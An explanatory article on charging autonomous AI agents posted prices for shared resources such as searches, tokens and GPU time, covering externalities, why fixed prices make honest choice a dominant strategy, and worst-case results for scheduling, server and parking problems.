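# Posted prices for metered resource use by autonomous AI agents

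## What does it mean to charge an AI agent a posted price for what it uses?

A posted price is a charge that a seller announces before the buyer decides, and that anyone can accept by paying it. Shops, toll roads and parking meters use posted prices. Computing services can also post prices for AI agents, with a charge for each web search, hour of machine time or token (a small chunk of text that a language model reads or writes). Each agent then decides how much to use. An AI agent here is a language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through software tools, reads the result and plans again. It works for a principal, the person or organization whose task it carries out.

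The reason to charge agents is that they often share what they use. In a shared deployment, several agents draw on one pool of computing power, tool calls or prepaid credit, and an operator runs the pool and meters each agent's use. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government's industry department, describes a hypothetical case in which an organization gives a team of agents a fixed daily pool of credits to pay for API calls (requests from one program to another). Each agent calls the API freely to advance its own task, with no reason to hold back. Together they exhaust the pool well before it resets, and every task stalls, even those of agents that used little. Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint would fix this, because unrestrained agents would take whatever the restrained ones left.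 The controls they list include pricing, quotas and rationing.

Deployments like this already exist. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes software that a company can place between its developers and the provider of the Claude models. By default, every request uses one shared credential, so the provider's bill shows the total but not how much each developer spent. The documentation warns that without a limit for each developer, "one runaway agent fleet can spend the organization's entire commitment." After each response, the gateway counts the tokens and converts them to dollars. It meters use without charging developers for it, because the dollars count only toward a limit, past which the gateway refuses requests. Below that limit, another request costs the developer nothing.

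An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on others rather than on the party whose action caused it. In the credit pool, an agent's call at nine in the morning creates an externality if it leaves another agent without credit at noon. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models agents that share a capacity *C* and whose utility rises with the amount they request, so every request can be reasonable on its own while the total exceeds *C*. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same concept to congestion among users of shared AI services and treats pricing as one way to allocate the scarce capacity. Experimenters have also begun to build such settings. In *Worse Together* (2026), the agents of 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight token budget smaller than their total demand.

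### Waste in five searches

The problem is waste, meaning use that is worth less to the principal than the cost it imposes on everyone, and heavy use isn't necessarily wasteful.

Suppose an agent researches a question by searching the web. Its first search is worth 10 cents to its principal, and the next four are worth 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 cents, because each finds less new information. Each search costs the deployment 2 cents. If searching is free to the agent, it makes all five searches, because even the last one adds something. The principal gets 20.5 cents of value and the deployment pays 10 cents, for a net gain of 10.5 cents.

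Now the operator charges 2 cents a search. The agent makes three searches and stops, because a fourth would be worth 1 cent and cost 2. The value falls to 19 cents, the cost falls to 6, and the net gain rises by 2.5 cents to 13. The increase comes from dropping the last two searches, which together were worth 1.5 cents and cost 4.

The figure of 2 cents is realistic. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists web search at $10 per 1,000 searches, or 1 cent each, and Anthropic also bills the retrieved text as input to the model. Retrieving 2,500 tokens, about the length Anthropic gives for an average web page, adds another cent at the Claude Opus 5.5 rate of $4 per million input tokens.

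The net gain excludes the 6 cents that the agent pays, because that money only moves from the principal to the operator. It does matter to the principal, who does better with free searches (20.5 cents) than with priced ones (19 minus 6, or 13 cents) as long as someone else covers the bill. Suppose instead that ten principals run identical agents and split the deployment's costs equally. An extra search adds 2 cents to the bill but only 0.2 cents to the share of the principal whose agent made it, so even the fifth search, worth 0.5 cents, looks worthwhile. All ten agents make five searches, and each principal owes 10 cents and is left with 10.5. If each principal instead pays 2 cents for every search its own agent makes, each is left with 13 cents.

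A price can also be too high.

| Price per search | Searches made | Value to principal | Cost to deployment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 5 | 20.5 cents | 10 cents | 10.5 cents |
| 0.75 cents | 4 | 20 cents | 8 cents | 12 cents |
| 2 cents | 3 | 19 cents | 6 cents | 13 cents |
| 4 cents | 2 | 16 cents | 4 cents | 12 cents |

At a price of 4 cents, the agent skips the third search, which was worth 3 cents and would have cost only 2. Any price above 1 cent and below 3 leads to the same three searches, so this operator can misjudge the cost by a fair margin and lose nothing. The operator has this room for error only because the example has five large, separate choices. With many small ones, most pricing errors would lose some money.

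In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) sketched a system in which the owners of storage and processor time charge programs for using them. They counted the cost of a resource as its opportunity cost, meaning what others give up when someone uses it. When a credit pool is nearly empty, the opportunity cost of a search is whatever the next agent could have done with the same credit, which can be worth far more than the provider's bill.

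### Static and dynamic prices

The most familiar posted prices in this area are providers' price lists, which are menus that set a charge for each option and let the buyer choose. For its Claude Fable 5.2 model, Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. These prices are halved if the customer can wait for batch processing and doubled for faster output. Anthropic also charges $0.08 per hour of running time for agents that run on its servers. In its *Flagship models* price list, OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web search calls, $2.50 per 1,000 searches of stored files, and $0.03 per 20-minute session for the smallest container (an isolated environment for running code).

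These lists cover only what the provider supplies, not the delay or lost credit that one agent causes another inside a customer's deployment. If all the agents share a credential, the agent making the call may not face the provider's price at all. An operator who wants an agent to stop after three searches usually has to post its own price.

A static price is one the operator sets once and never changes, such as 2 cents a search at all hours. A dynamic price is one the operator updates between requests, based only on what has already happened. For example, the operator might charge 2 cents a search while more than half of the day's credit remains and 5 cents after that. *Pricing Online Decisions* (Cohen, Eden and colleagues, 2015) gives two examples from outside computing, varying express-lane tolls and San Francisco's parking prices, which depend on how congested the parking is.

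In Cohen and colleagues' model, agents arrive one after another. Before agent *i* arrives, the pricing rule sets a public charge *P<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) for every option *s* open to that agent, and the agent then chooses. The charges can depend on what earlier agents did, but not on agent *i*'s own request. Cohen and colleagues also prefer rules that need little information about the past. In parking, for example, sensors can show which spaces are free, but finding out where each driver was going would be intrusive and impractical. Similarly, the operator of a shared deployment can meter calls and tokens, but not what the task was worth.

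The term "posted price" does not always mean that every buyer sees the same price. *Pricing Multi-Unit Markets* (2017) notes that several posted-price schemes set a different price for each buyer, while others ignore the buyer's identity. For a shared deployment, the safer meaning is a price that ignores identity, because an agent then gains nothing by posing as a different customer.

### What the agent gains by choosing honestly

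The theory of posted prices describes an agent's preferences by quasi-linear utility, which is the value of an outcome minus the money paid for it. ("Agent" in this literature means any self-interested party, whether a driver, a firm or a program.) In the notation of Cohen and colleagues, an agent that privately values option *s* at *t*(*s*) gets

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*s*) = *t*(*s*) − *P<sub>i</sub>*(*s*).

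The searching agent can run from zero to five searches. At 2 cents each, two searches give 16 − 4 = 12 cents, three give 19 − 6 = 13, and four give 20 − 8 = 12, so three is best. The formula gives a cent the same weight however much the agent has already spent, so it fits poorly when an agent is close to the end of a fixed budget.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the other agents do. When the price is fixed at 2 cents before the request, making three searches is best whether the others make none or a thousand, because they can no longer change what this agent pays. With the free credit pool, the best choice depends on the others. An agent that expects them to use up the credit by noon has good reason to take what it can at nine.

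An agent consumes truthfully when it uses the amount that maximizes its true value minus the posted charge, and it gains nothing by misrepresenting that value. The searching agent makes three searches and never has to declare what they are worth. If the operator instead gave out free searches according to how urgent each agent said its task was, an agent would benefit from describing every task as an emergency. Reid and colleagues list misreported priority or need among the ways agents may compete for a shared resource, and Cohen and colleagues expect that agents facing a central scheduler without payments "will lie shamelessly." "Truthful" here describes only how much an agent uses, and the agent may still be dishonest about everything else.

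Even if every agent chooses truthfully, the overall result can be poor, because the operator sets prices without knowing which requests will come later. It may sell credit cheaply in the morning that would have been worth much more in the afternoon. Computer scientists measure this loss by the competitive ratio, the worst-case gap between a rule that does not know the future and the best plan made in hindsight. If a pricing rule costs three times as much as the hindsight plan in the worst case, the ratio is 3. *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* (2017) uses this measure and notes that posted prices can do no better than the best online algorithm, a central scheduler that sees each request as it arrives and imposes a decision. Cohen and colleagues call the same comparison the "price of anarchy" when the agents make the decisions themselves.

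### Caps, rate limits and auctions

A price per unit puts a charge on every search and leaves the number of searches to the agent.

A budget cap is a hard limit on total spending or calls. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a cap of $500 a month for customers on the Start tier, and in *Agent Contracts* (2026) an orchestrating agent gives its workers bounded shares of a parent budget. A rate limit restricts how much an agent can use in a given period, regardless of whether the use is worth its cost. For instance, one team within an organization might be limited to 30,000 input tokens a minute. An auction uses the agents' bids to determine who gets the resource and what they pay. Drexler and Miller (1988) proposed allocating processor time this way in *Incentive Engineering*.

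A single deployment can combine several of these. Anthropic's customers, for example, pay a price per token and are also subject to a monthly cap and a rate limit.

### Three assumptions about the agent

A driver at a parking meter spends her own money, reads the price on the sign and risks a fine if she doesn't pay. An AI agent has none of this unless someone builds it in. The argument from the five searches needs an agent that meets three conditions:

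1. **It weighs money against results.** A charge of 2 cents has to count against a search worth 1 cent. An agent whose only goal is to finish the task as well as possible makes all five searches at 2 cents, just as it does when they are free.
2. **It knows what its options cost.** A flat fee per search is easy to compare with the value of a search. A price per token is harder to use, because the agent may not know in advance how many tokens a request will consume.
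3. **It cannot avoid the charge.** If the agent can search through another team's credential, or break off a request before the meter counts it, the posted price is no longer the price it faces. Anthropic closes one such gap in its gateway by also metering requests that the client aborts partway, with an estimate based on the text already sent.

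## Why does a price fixed before the request arrives make honest choice a dominant strategy?

If an agent weighs money, knows its costs and cannot avoid the charge, honest choice is its best policy under any posted price. The proof is short and uses a model from Cohen and colleagues, in which each agent makes the online algorithm's decision about its own request, instead of a central scheduler. The operator can only attach a charge to each option.

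An agent's type *t* is its private list of what each option is worth to it, given what earlier agents have done. Some of these values can be negative, such as that of a distant parking space that requires a long walk. As before, the agent picks the option *s* with the largest value minus posted charge, *t*(*s*) − *P<sub>i</sub>*(*s*).

### The proof

Take the agent whose five searches are worth 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0.5 cents, and a posted price of 2 cents a search.

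1. When the agent arrives, the operator has already fixed the list of charges, so nothing this agent does now can change it.
2. Later agents cannot change the list either, because they arrive after this agent has chosen and paid.
3. The agent therefore faces one fixed payoff for each option. Running from zero to five searches, it nets 0, 8, 12, 13, 12 or 10.5 cents.
4. To act on false values is to choose what would suit some other agent. If this agent behaved as though every search were worth 10 cents, it would make all five and net 10.5. Any pretense leads to one of the same six payoffs, and none of them is above 13.

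In symbols, if *s*\* is the agent's true favorite at the posted charges, then for every other option *s*

*t*(*s*\*) − *P<sub>i</sub>*(*s*\*) ≥ *t*(*s*) − *P<sub>i</sub>*(*s*).

That is simply what "favorite" means, so once the charges are out of the agent's reach there is nothing left to prove.

Earlier agents influence the posted prices. If heavy use in the morning leads the operator to raise the price to 5 cents, an agent's best choice falls from three searches to two. The dominant strategy is therefore to choose whichever option the agent prefers at the posted prices, and the resulting number of searches depends on the price.

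Step 2 also assumes that later agents' actions don't affect the agent's value. In *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices*, where each agent chooses a machine for its job, each machine finishes its jobs in order of arrival, so a later job can't delay an earlier one. If a machine divided its time among all waiting jobs, each new job would slow the others, and the best machine for a job could depend on which jobs arrived later.

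### Truthful auctions as price menus

In *Competitive analysis of incentive compatible on-line auctions*, Lavi and Nisan (2004) characterized exactly which rules make honesty dominant in auctions where bidders arrive at different times and the auctioneer must settle each bid at once. All of them amount to offering the bidder a price menu.

Xi Li (2006) sets out the definition and the theorem in lecture slides on the paper. A bid lists what the bidder says the first unit is worth, then the second, and so on. An auction is "based on supply curves" if the auctioneer, before receiving bid *i*, uses the earlier bids to fix a price *p<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) for the *j*-th unit. Writing *b<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) for the bid on that unit, the auctioneer sells the quantity *q* that maximizes

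∑<sub>*j*=1..*q*</sub> (*b<sub>i</sub>*(*j*) − *p<sub>i</sub>*(*j*))

and collects the sum of the prices of those *q* units. A deterministic online auction makes true bidding a dominant strategy if and only if it has this form. The price can differ from unit to unit. If the first search costs 1 cent, the second 2 and the third 4, the searching agent honestly buys two and pays 3 cents.

The proof above covers one direction of the theorem. Nisan gives a short argument for the other in a textbook introduction to mechanism design, the study of rules that turn people's reports into outcomes and payments. With everyone else's bids fixed, an auctioneer might sell an agent three searches for 6 cents if the agent submits one bid and for 9 cents if it submits another. An agent whose true values match the 9-cent bid would then submit the 6-cent bid and save 3 cents. So in a truthful auction, the price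 of a given quantity can't depend on the agent's own bid.

Now suppose each quantity does have a single price, at 2 cents a search, but the auctioneer sells the agent only two searches when it bids truthfully. The agent nets 12 cents. Another bid would bring it three searches and a net of 13 cents, so it submits that bid instead. To make honest bidding optimal, the auctioneer must therefore always give the agent its favorite among the quantities that some bid could obtain, which is the same as letting it choose from a price list.

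Nisan's result applies well beyond auctions held one bidder at a time. Economists call its first half the taxation principle, which *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) traces to work by Hammond in 1979. In general, an agent's menu can depend on what all the other agents report. An online auctioneer can use only earlier bids, so the menu is fixed before the agent bids and the operator can post it.

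### What the price may depend on

Cohen and colleagues write that the operator posts prices "without knowing the future events or even the current event," and they conclude that honest choice is dominant. This description combines ignorance of the current request with ignorance of later ones, but the proof does not require the operator to be ignorant of later requests. It requires that the agent's own report or behavior cannot change its charges.

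Suppose an operator can forecast the afternoon's demand perfectly and knows that every search sold this morning will displace one worth 5 cents to another agent. At nine o'clock it posts a price of 5 cents. The searching agent buys two searches, nets 6 cents, and could not do better by misrepresenting what they are worth to it. Honest choice is still dominant even though the price reflects a perfect forecast, because the price was fixed before the agent's request arrived.

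*Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* gives a small example with two machines, one twice as fast as the other. The first job to arrive would take half an hour on the fast machine and an hour on the slow one. The second would take one hour on the fast machine and two on the slow one. Without charges, both jobs choose the fast machine, and the last finishes after an hour and a half. A charge on the fast machine worth slightly more than half an hour of waiting sends the first job to the slow machine, and both jobs finish within an hour. The operator had to know which jobs were coming to choose that charge. Neither job's owner can gain by misstating its size, because the charge doesn't depend on what they report.

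A price fixed in advance keeps honest choice dominant even when the operator knows what each option is worth to the arriving agent. In one part of *Pricing Multi-Unit Markets*, the designer knows every buyer's valuation before setting prices, and the buyers still do best by taking their favorite bundle. If the designer also knows the order of arrival, and each further unit is worth no more to a buyer than the last, posted prices can achieve the highest total value possible. If the designer knows nothing about the valuations, posted prices cannot provide any non-trivial guarantee on total value.

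In the opposite case, an operator knows nothing about the future but asks each agent whether its task is urgent, and charges 1.5 cents a search for urgent tasks and 2.5 cents for routine ones. The searching agent has a routine task. If it says so, it makes three searches and nets 19 − 7.5 = 11.5 cents. If it claims urgency, it makes the same three searches and nets 19 − 4.5 = 14.5 cents. Although the operator set both rates before the agent arrived, the agent still gains 3 cents by lying, because its statement determines which rate applies.

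Ordinary scheduling algorithms have this weakness when they place jobs by declared size. If a scheduler sent small jobs to the slower of the two machines above, the first job's owner would have a reason to overstate its size, because the job would then finish in half an hour.

An operator can charge more as an agent takes more and still be selling from a menu. If the fourth search costs more than the third, an agent pays the higher price only by making a fourth search, whereas under the urgency rule the same three searches have two prices.

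Honest choice can also be dominant when the price isn't fixed in advance. In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Nobody knows the price until all the bids are in, yet bidding one's true value is dominant because an agent "does not affect the price it faces," as Parkes (2007) writes in *Online Mechanisms*. If the strongest rival bids 6 cents for the last search in the pool, an agent that values it at 10 cents pays 6 whether it bids 7 or 100. Posting the price first is an easy way to keep the agent from affecting it.

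Honest choice is still a dominant strategy when prices are random, as long as they are drawn before the request arrives. Cohen and colleagues price parking this way, drawing the charges before each car arrives. Whatever the draw, the driver cannot change the charges, so the best choice is the same as if the operator had set them deliberately.

### No reports to collect or trust

If a mechanism gives agents no reason to lie, theorists often assume that the agents may as well report their full types. Cohen and colleagues consider this problematic or absurd in many settings. A supermarket can see what its customers buy, but it can hardly interview them at length about their preferences, and a full report may also seriously breach privacy. To report its full type, the searching agent would have to declare five numbers. When it buys three searches at a posted price of 2 cents, the operator learns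 only that the third was worth at least 2 cents and the fourth at most 2 cents, and it needs only the number of searches to bill the agent.

An agent that reports its values must also trust the operator to use them as promised. That trust can be misplaced even when nobody intends to deceive. Shengwu Li recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024) that Google wrongly told advertisers that its early auction format rewarded true bids, and that the program matching American medical graduates to hospitals once made a similar mistake. An agent facing a posted price can check its own arithmetic without knowing how the operator set the price.

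Participants can also miss a dominant strategy when one exists. Shengwu Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and colleagues told each subject what a virtual prize was worth to them. They then ran either second-price auctions or ascending auctions, in which the price rises until one bidder remains. The two formats are equivalent in theory, and in both the price equals the second-highest value if everyone bids truthfully. That happened in 76 percent of the ascending auctions but in no more than 20 percent of the second-price auctions, where prices still differed from the predicted level after 30 rounds.

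Shengwu Li's explanation is that a sealed-bid bidder has to work through what each possible rival bid would mean. His stricter standard, obvious dominance, removes that need. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at the point where an agent might first depart from it, the worst result of staying is at least as good as the best result of departing. Under a posted price, three searches net 13 cents for certain and the best alternative nets 12, so choosing three easily meets the standard. Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, likewise rank posted prices as simpler than ascending auctions.

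How an operator explains the rules may also help. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) proposes telling each participant in a matching system that they will receive their favorite option from a menu determined only by other people's reports. The argument for honesty then fits in one sentence. A posted price is already a menu, so it doesn't need to be redescribed this way.

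### Truthful does not mean efficient

The proof holds whether or not the price is a good one. At 11 cents a search, the searching agent honestly buys nothing, because even its first search is worth only 10 cents. The net gain is zero, compared with 13 cents at a price of 2 cents. Free searches also have a posted price, which is zero, and the agent is just as honest when it makes the two wasted searches that price leads to. In each case, the agent does what is best for itself at the posted price, and it takes account of what its searches cost everyone else only through that price.

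An operator can also change how much money it collects without changing what agents do. In Nisan's analysis, honesty remains a dominant strategy when an added payment doesn't depend on the agent's own report. If every agent with access to the deployment owes 5 cents a day, including those that never search, all six payoffs fall by 5 cents and three searches is still best. But if an agent can avoid the fee by leaving, it will leave when the fee is 14 cents, because the searches net it only 13.

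### Ties and arrival times

At exactly 3 cents a search, the searching agent nets 10 cents from either two or three searches. Both choices are honest, and the operator cannot tell in advance which the agent will make. *Pricing Multi-Unit Markets* has an example in which such a tie affects other buyers. Three identical items are for sale at 4 each, and two buyers each value one, two and three items at 5, 9 and 11. The first buyer is indifferent between one item and two. If either buyer takes two, all three items sell and the total value is 14, but if both take one, the total is 10. A price of 3.99 would remove the tie. Cohen and colleagues let agents break ties as they like and judge a pricing rule by the worst outcome that could result.

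Ties also let a truthful auction do slightly more than posted prices can. An auctioneer who collects bids could settle the tie at 3 cents by giving three searches to agents with a high value for the first search and two to the rest. No agent would gain by lying, since both options are worth the same to it. *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* points out that a posted price can't reproduce this, because the agents break the ties themselves.

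The model also leaves out agents that choose when to arrive. Cohen and colleagues mostly assume that each agent arrives at a given time and decides immediately, though they acknowledge that drivers might circle the block until parking prices change. An agent facing 5 cents a search now and 2 cents after midnight can choose between two price lists. If its task can wait, it nets 13 cents instead of 6 by coming back later. Parkes finds the same problem in a sequence of second-price auctions. A buyer who can wait may gain by delaying a bid, and bidding one's true value on arrival becomes dominant again only if every buyer is too impatient to wait.

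## Can prices set without knowledge of later requests reduce the costs that agents impose on each other?

Prices set without knowledge of later requests often reduce the costs that agents impose on each other, sometimes enormously. On most problems theorists have studied, dynamic prices do roughly as well as a central scheduler. Static prices can do far worse, and on one kind of scheduling problem even dynamic prices do essentially no better than free use in the worst case.

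Pricing a web search was simple because each search cost the deployment 2 cents, regardless of later requests. In many settings, though, one agent's choice affects later agents, for example by leaving them a longer queue, an occupied parking space or the wrong software loaded. The operator has to post its prices before it knows how much harm a choice will do, because the harm depends on requests that haven't arrived yet.

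The results in this area are theorems about competitive ratios, so they describe worst cases. Options now have costs instead of values, and each agent picks the option that minimizes its own cost plus the charge. As before, the charges don't count toward the total cost.

### Keeping the right model loaded

Cohen and colleagues begin with metrical task systems, a general model that goes back to Borodin, Linial and Saks. The system is always in one of *m* states. Switching from state *s* to state *t* costs *d<sub>st</sub>*, the same in both directions, and a detour through a third state never costs less than switching directly. Each task has a processing cost for each state. The aim is to keep the total cost of switching and processing low.

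Suppose several agents share a GPU (a processor that runs AI models) that can hold only one language model at a time. The state is whichever model is loaded, and loading another takes 10 minutes. The GPU holds model A at first. A thousand jobs arrive one after another, and each takes 1 minute on model A but almost no time on model B. Each agent has to wait for its own job and for any switch it makes.

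Loading B takes an agent 10 minutes and saves it only 1, so no agent switches, and the thousand jobs take 1,000 minutes in total. Switching at the start would have reduced the total to 10 minutes. With two thousand jobs the ratio between these totals would double, so without charges the loss can grow without limit. The externality here is a benefit, because an agent that loaded B would help every later agent and get nothing in return.

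Cohen and colleagues prove that, with the right surcharges, the total cost is at most 16(*m* − 1) times that of the hindsight plan, plus a fixed amount. Theorists write this ratio as O(*m*) because it grows at most in proportion to *m*. No deterministic online algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than 2*m* − 1, even if it can dictate what agents do, so the prices come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

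For ten models, that guaranteed constant is 144, compared with 19 for the best algorithm. The theorem rules out losses that grow without limit, but it is little help in predicting how well the prices would work on a typical day.

### How the surcharges work

The prices steer agents along a path that the operator computes in a simulation. The path cycles through a fixed sequence of states, such as A, B, A, B. The simulated system stays in each state until the work done there equals the cost of moving to the next, then moves. Total switching cost therefore never exceeds total work. Borodin and colleagues showed that with a well-chosen sequence, this "traversal algorithm" has a competitive ratio of 8(*m* − 1).

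The simulated system may split a task between states. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a task costs 3 in state 1 and 6 in state 2, and the two states are 2 apart. The traversal algorithm does two-thirds of the task in state 1, at a cost of 2, then moves to state 2 and does the rest, also at a cost of 2. Real agents do each task in a single state, so the real system can get ahead of the simulated one or fall behind it.

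Before each agent arrives, the operator sets the charges as follows:

1. It finds the stretch of the sequence between the real system's position and the simulated one. For every state on that stretch, it posts a negative charge that cancels the cost of switching there. The agent then compares these states by processing cost alone.
2. For a state further along the sequence, it also cancels the switching cost, but adds the distance along the sequence from the end of the stretch to that state.
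3. After the agent has chosen, the operator records the state and the work done there. It then works out the lowest cost the task could have had in every other state, given that the agent preferred the one it took.
4. It feeds these figures into the simulation, which moves forward accordingly.

On the shared GPU, both charges are zero for the first ten jobs, and the agents stay with model A. Those jobs take 10 minutes in total, the same time as a switch, so the simulation moves to B and the charge for B drops to minus 10 minutes. The eleventh agent can spend 1 minute on A, or load B and be credited for the full 10 minutes the switch takes. It loads B, and every later job takes practically no time. The total is 20 minutes, compared with 10 for the hindsight plan and 1,000 with no charges.

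Raising every charge by the same amount leaves all choices unchanged, so instead of paying anyone to switch, the operator can post a charge worth 10 minutes for staying on A and nothing for loading B.

Step 3 is needed because the operator never sees what a task would have cost in the states the agent rejected. The step's figures may understate those costs but never overstate them, and Cohen and colleagues prove that lower task costs cannot raise the cost of the simulated traversal. Following the traversal without splitting tasks at most doubles the cost, which raises 8(*m* − 1) to 16(*m* − 1).

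### Vans and parking spaces

In the *k*-server problem, *k* servers, such as repair vans, are at different points, and each request requires one of them to travel to a given place. If customers call the nearest van, the total distance can again grow without limit. Suppose one van is at kilometer 0 of a road and another at kilometer 10, and requests alternate between kilometers 1 and 0. The nearer van shuttles back and forth forever, although the other van could end this with a single 9-kilometer trip to kilometer 1.

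For two vans, a simple price fixes this. Cohen and colleagues set each van's charge at half the distance it has already traveled, which reproduces an algorithm by Irani and Rubinfeld. In the example, the first van grows more expensive until, after at most 18 kilometers of driving, a customer at kilometer 1 calls the second van. That van has driven only 9 kilometers, so for a while it is cheap enough that even customers at kilometer 0, where the first van is standing, prefer it. Once the two charges differ by less than the equivalent of one kilometer, each van stays at its own point from then on. By then they have driven at most 35 kilometers in total. For two servers, the guaranteed ratio is 10 on any map.

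For *k* servers on a line, such as vans on a road, the prices achieve a competitive ratio of *k*, which no deterministic algorithm can beat. The prices are based on an algorithm that moves the nearest van on each side toward the customer at equal speed until one arrives. A customer calls only one van, so the operator simulates this algorithm and uses the simulation to decide which real van should answer a call from each point on the road.

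It then turns those decisions into prices. Suppose calls from below kilometer 7 should go to the van at kilometer 0, and calls from above it to the van at kilometer 10. A customer at kilometer 7 is 7 kilometers from the first van and 3 from the second. If the second van costs more by the equivalent of 4 kilometers of travel, that customer is indifferent, and customers on either side prefer the intended van. *Dynamic Pricing of Servers on Trees* (Cohen, Eden and colleagues, 2019) later extended the ratio of *k* to road networks without loops.

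The gap between free and priced use is largest for parking. Each driver has a destination on a street and takes the space with the lowest sum of distance and fee. Suppose there are empty spaces at 0, 2, 4, 8 and 16 meters, and drivers arrive with destinations at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 meters, in that order. Parking is free, and a driver who is equally close to two spaces takes the one on the right. The first driver takes the space at 2 meters, so the second has to go to 4, the third to 8, the fourth to 16 and the last back to 0. The distances between their spaces and their destinations add up to 31 meters. If the first driver had taken the space at 0, the total would have been 1 meter.

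Each additional driver can double the loss, so with *n* drivers, free parking can lead to a total distance on the order of 2<sup>*n*</sup> times that of the best plan. Cohen and colleagues reduce this loss with random fees. They take the nearest free spaces to the left and right of an occupied block and draw the difference between the two fees uniformly from −*d* to *d*, where *d* is the distance between the spaces. A driver whose destination is 20 meters from the left space and 80 from the right then has an 80 percent chance of parking in the left space. In the example with five drivers, the random fees reduce the expected total distance from 31 meters to 5.

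In general, the expected ratio grows only with the logarithm of the longest distance between spaces divided by the shortest. *An O(log n)-Competitive Posted-Price Algorithm for Online Matching on the Line* (Arndt, Ascher and Pruhs, 2023) gives a ratio that grows with the logarithm of the number of spaces, regardless of the distances between them.

### Jobs that choose machines

Queues for computers are closer to a shared deployment. In *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices*, jobs arrive one at a time, and each joins the queue of the machine where its own finishing time plus the posted charge is lowest. The operator wants to minimize the makespan, which is the time when the last job finishes.

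The earlier example with two machines belongs to this model, with speeds of 1 and 1/2 and jobs of size 1/2 and 1. A charge just above 1/2 on the fast machine cuts the makespan from 1.5 to 1:

| Job, in order of arrival | Cost on fast machine | Cost on slow machine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 1/2 | 1/2 + charge = just above 1 | 1 | Slow |
| Size 1 | 1 + charge = just above 1.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Fast |

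The same charge also works if the larger job comes first. Finding charges that work for any jobs in any order is harder.

The solution imitates an algorithm called Slow-Fit, which keeps fast machines free for large jobs that may come later. Slow-Fit uses an estimate Λ of the best possible makespan. It puts each job on the slowest machine that can finish it by time 2Λ, and doubles Λ if no machine can. Slow-Fit needs the job's size as input, which an operator posting prices does not know.

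With two machines, the operator can get around this. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> be the speeds of the slow and the fast machine, and ℓ<sub>1</sub> and ℓ<sub>2</sub> the time each needs to clear its queue. The slow machine is free, and the charge on the fast one is

*π*<sub>2</sub> = ℓ<sub>1</sub> − ℓ<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *s*<sub>1</sub>/*s*<sub>2</sub>)(2Λ − ℓ<sub>1</sub>).

The largest job that the slow machine can finish by time 2Λ has size *s*<sub>1</sub>(2Λ − ℓ<sub>1</sub>). The formula makes a job of exactly that size indifferent between the machines, just as the van prices do for the customer at kilometer 7. Smaller jobs lose less time on the slow machine, so they go there, while larger jobs pay for the fast machine. The formula does not depend on the job's size, so the operator can post the charge in advance.

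In the example, Λ is 1 and the first charge is 1. If the small job comes first, it goes to the slow machine, the charge rises to 1.5, and the large job goes to the fast machine. The makespan is 1. If the large job comes first, its cost is 2 on either machine. If it then goes to the slow machine, as it would under Slow-Fit, the makespan is 2, which is worse than with no charges. The formula protects against the worst sequences of jobs, but in exchange it sometimes does badly on easy ones.

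The formula relies on three assumptions: the machines have different speeds, indifferent jobs choose the slow one, and the operator knows an upper bound on the best makespan. To remove these assumptions, *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* replaces Slow-Fit with a variant called Flex-Fit, which allows several machines for the same job and can delay doubling its estimate when a job only just misses the time limit. Flex-Fit therefore works whichever machine an indifferent job chooses. The proof bounds the makespan at just over 12 times the optimum for any number of machines, compared with 8 times for Slow-Fit.

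The results depend on the kind of machines deployed. The table shows how the worst-case ratio grows with the number of machines, *m*, ignoring constant factors.

| Machines | No charges | Best online algorithm | Static prices | Dynamic prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | constant | constant | constant | constant |
| Related: each has its own speed | log *m* | constant | log *m* | constant |
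| Restricted: each job can use only some machines | log *m* | log *m* | log *m* | log *m* |
| Unrelated: a job's time on each machine can be anything | *m* | log *m* | *m* | *m* |

Dynamic prices improve on free choice only for related machines. With identical or restricted machines, free choice is already as good as any online algorithm, to within a constant factor.

### Why a static price wears off

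In every row of the table, static prices do no better than free use. A fixed charge on a machine affects a job the same way an existing queue does, and a few early jobs can cancel that effect by lengthening the queues on other machines.

In the same two-machine example, with times in hours, the fast machine carries a fixed charge worth just over half an hour. An extra job arrives first, needing 15 minutes on the fast machine or 30 on the slow one, and chooses the slow one because of the charge. The half-hour queue there offsets the charge on the fast machine, so the two original jobs both choose the fast machine, as they did when it was free. The last job finishes after an hour and a half, although a scheduler could have finished all three in an hour and a quarter.

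The general proof uses the same idea. At most *m* early jobs even out the sum of queue and charge across the machines. After that, jobs behave as though there were no charges, and an adversary can send the sequence that is worst when use is free. Setting the fixed charges at random doesn't help, because the adversary can send jobs so large that any charge is negligible by comparison.

This result covers only the case where the operator commits to its charges before seeing any jobs and the jobs are then as unfavorable as possible. An operator who knows its typical workload can choose a good fixed charge, as in the two-job example. Queues also drain during quiet hours, after which the charge has its full effect again. A static price is still the right choice when each use costs others the same amount at all times, as with the 2-cent searches.

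Frequent price changes make it hard for agents to plan, because they don't know what later prices will be. Cohen and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the operator ignores the most recent events when it sets prices, so it can announce those prices some time ahead. They leave open how much efficiency this would lose.

### Machines that suit different jobs

Unrelated machines, such as processors that each run some jobs well and others very slowly, are the hardest case for posted prices. A scheduler that sees each job before placing it can keep the worst-case ratio to the order of log *m*, where *m* is the number of machines. *Makespan Minimization via Posted Prices* proves that no posted prices can do better than the order of *m*, which agents already achieve when they choose machines freely without prices.

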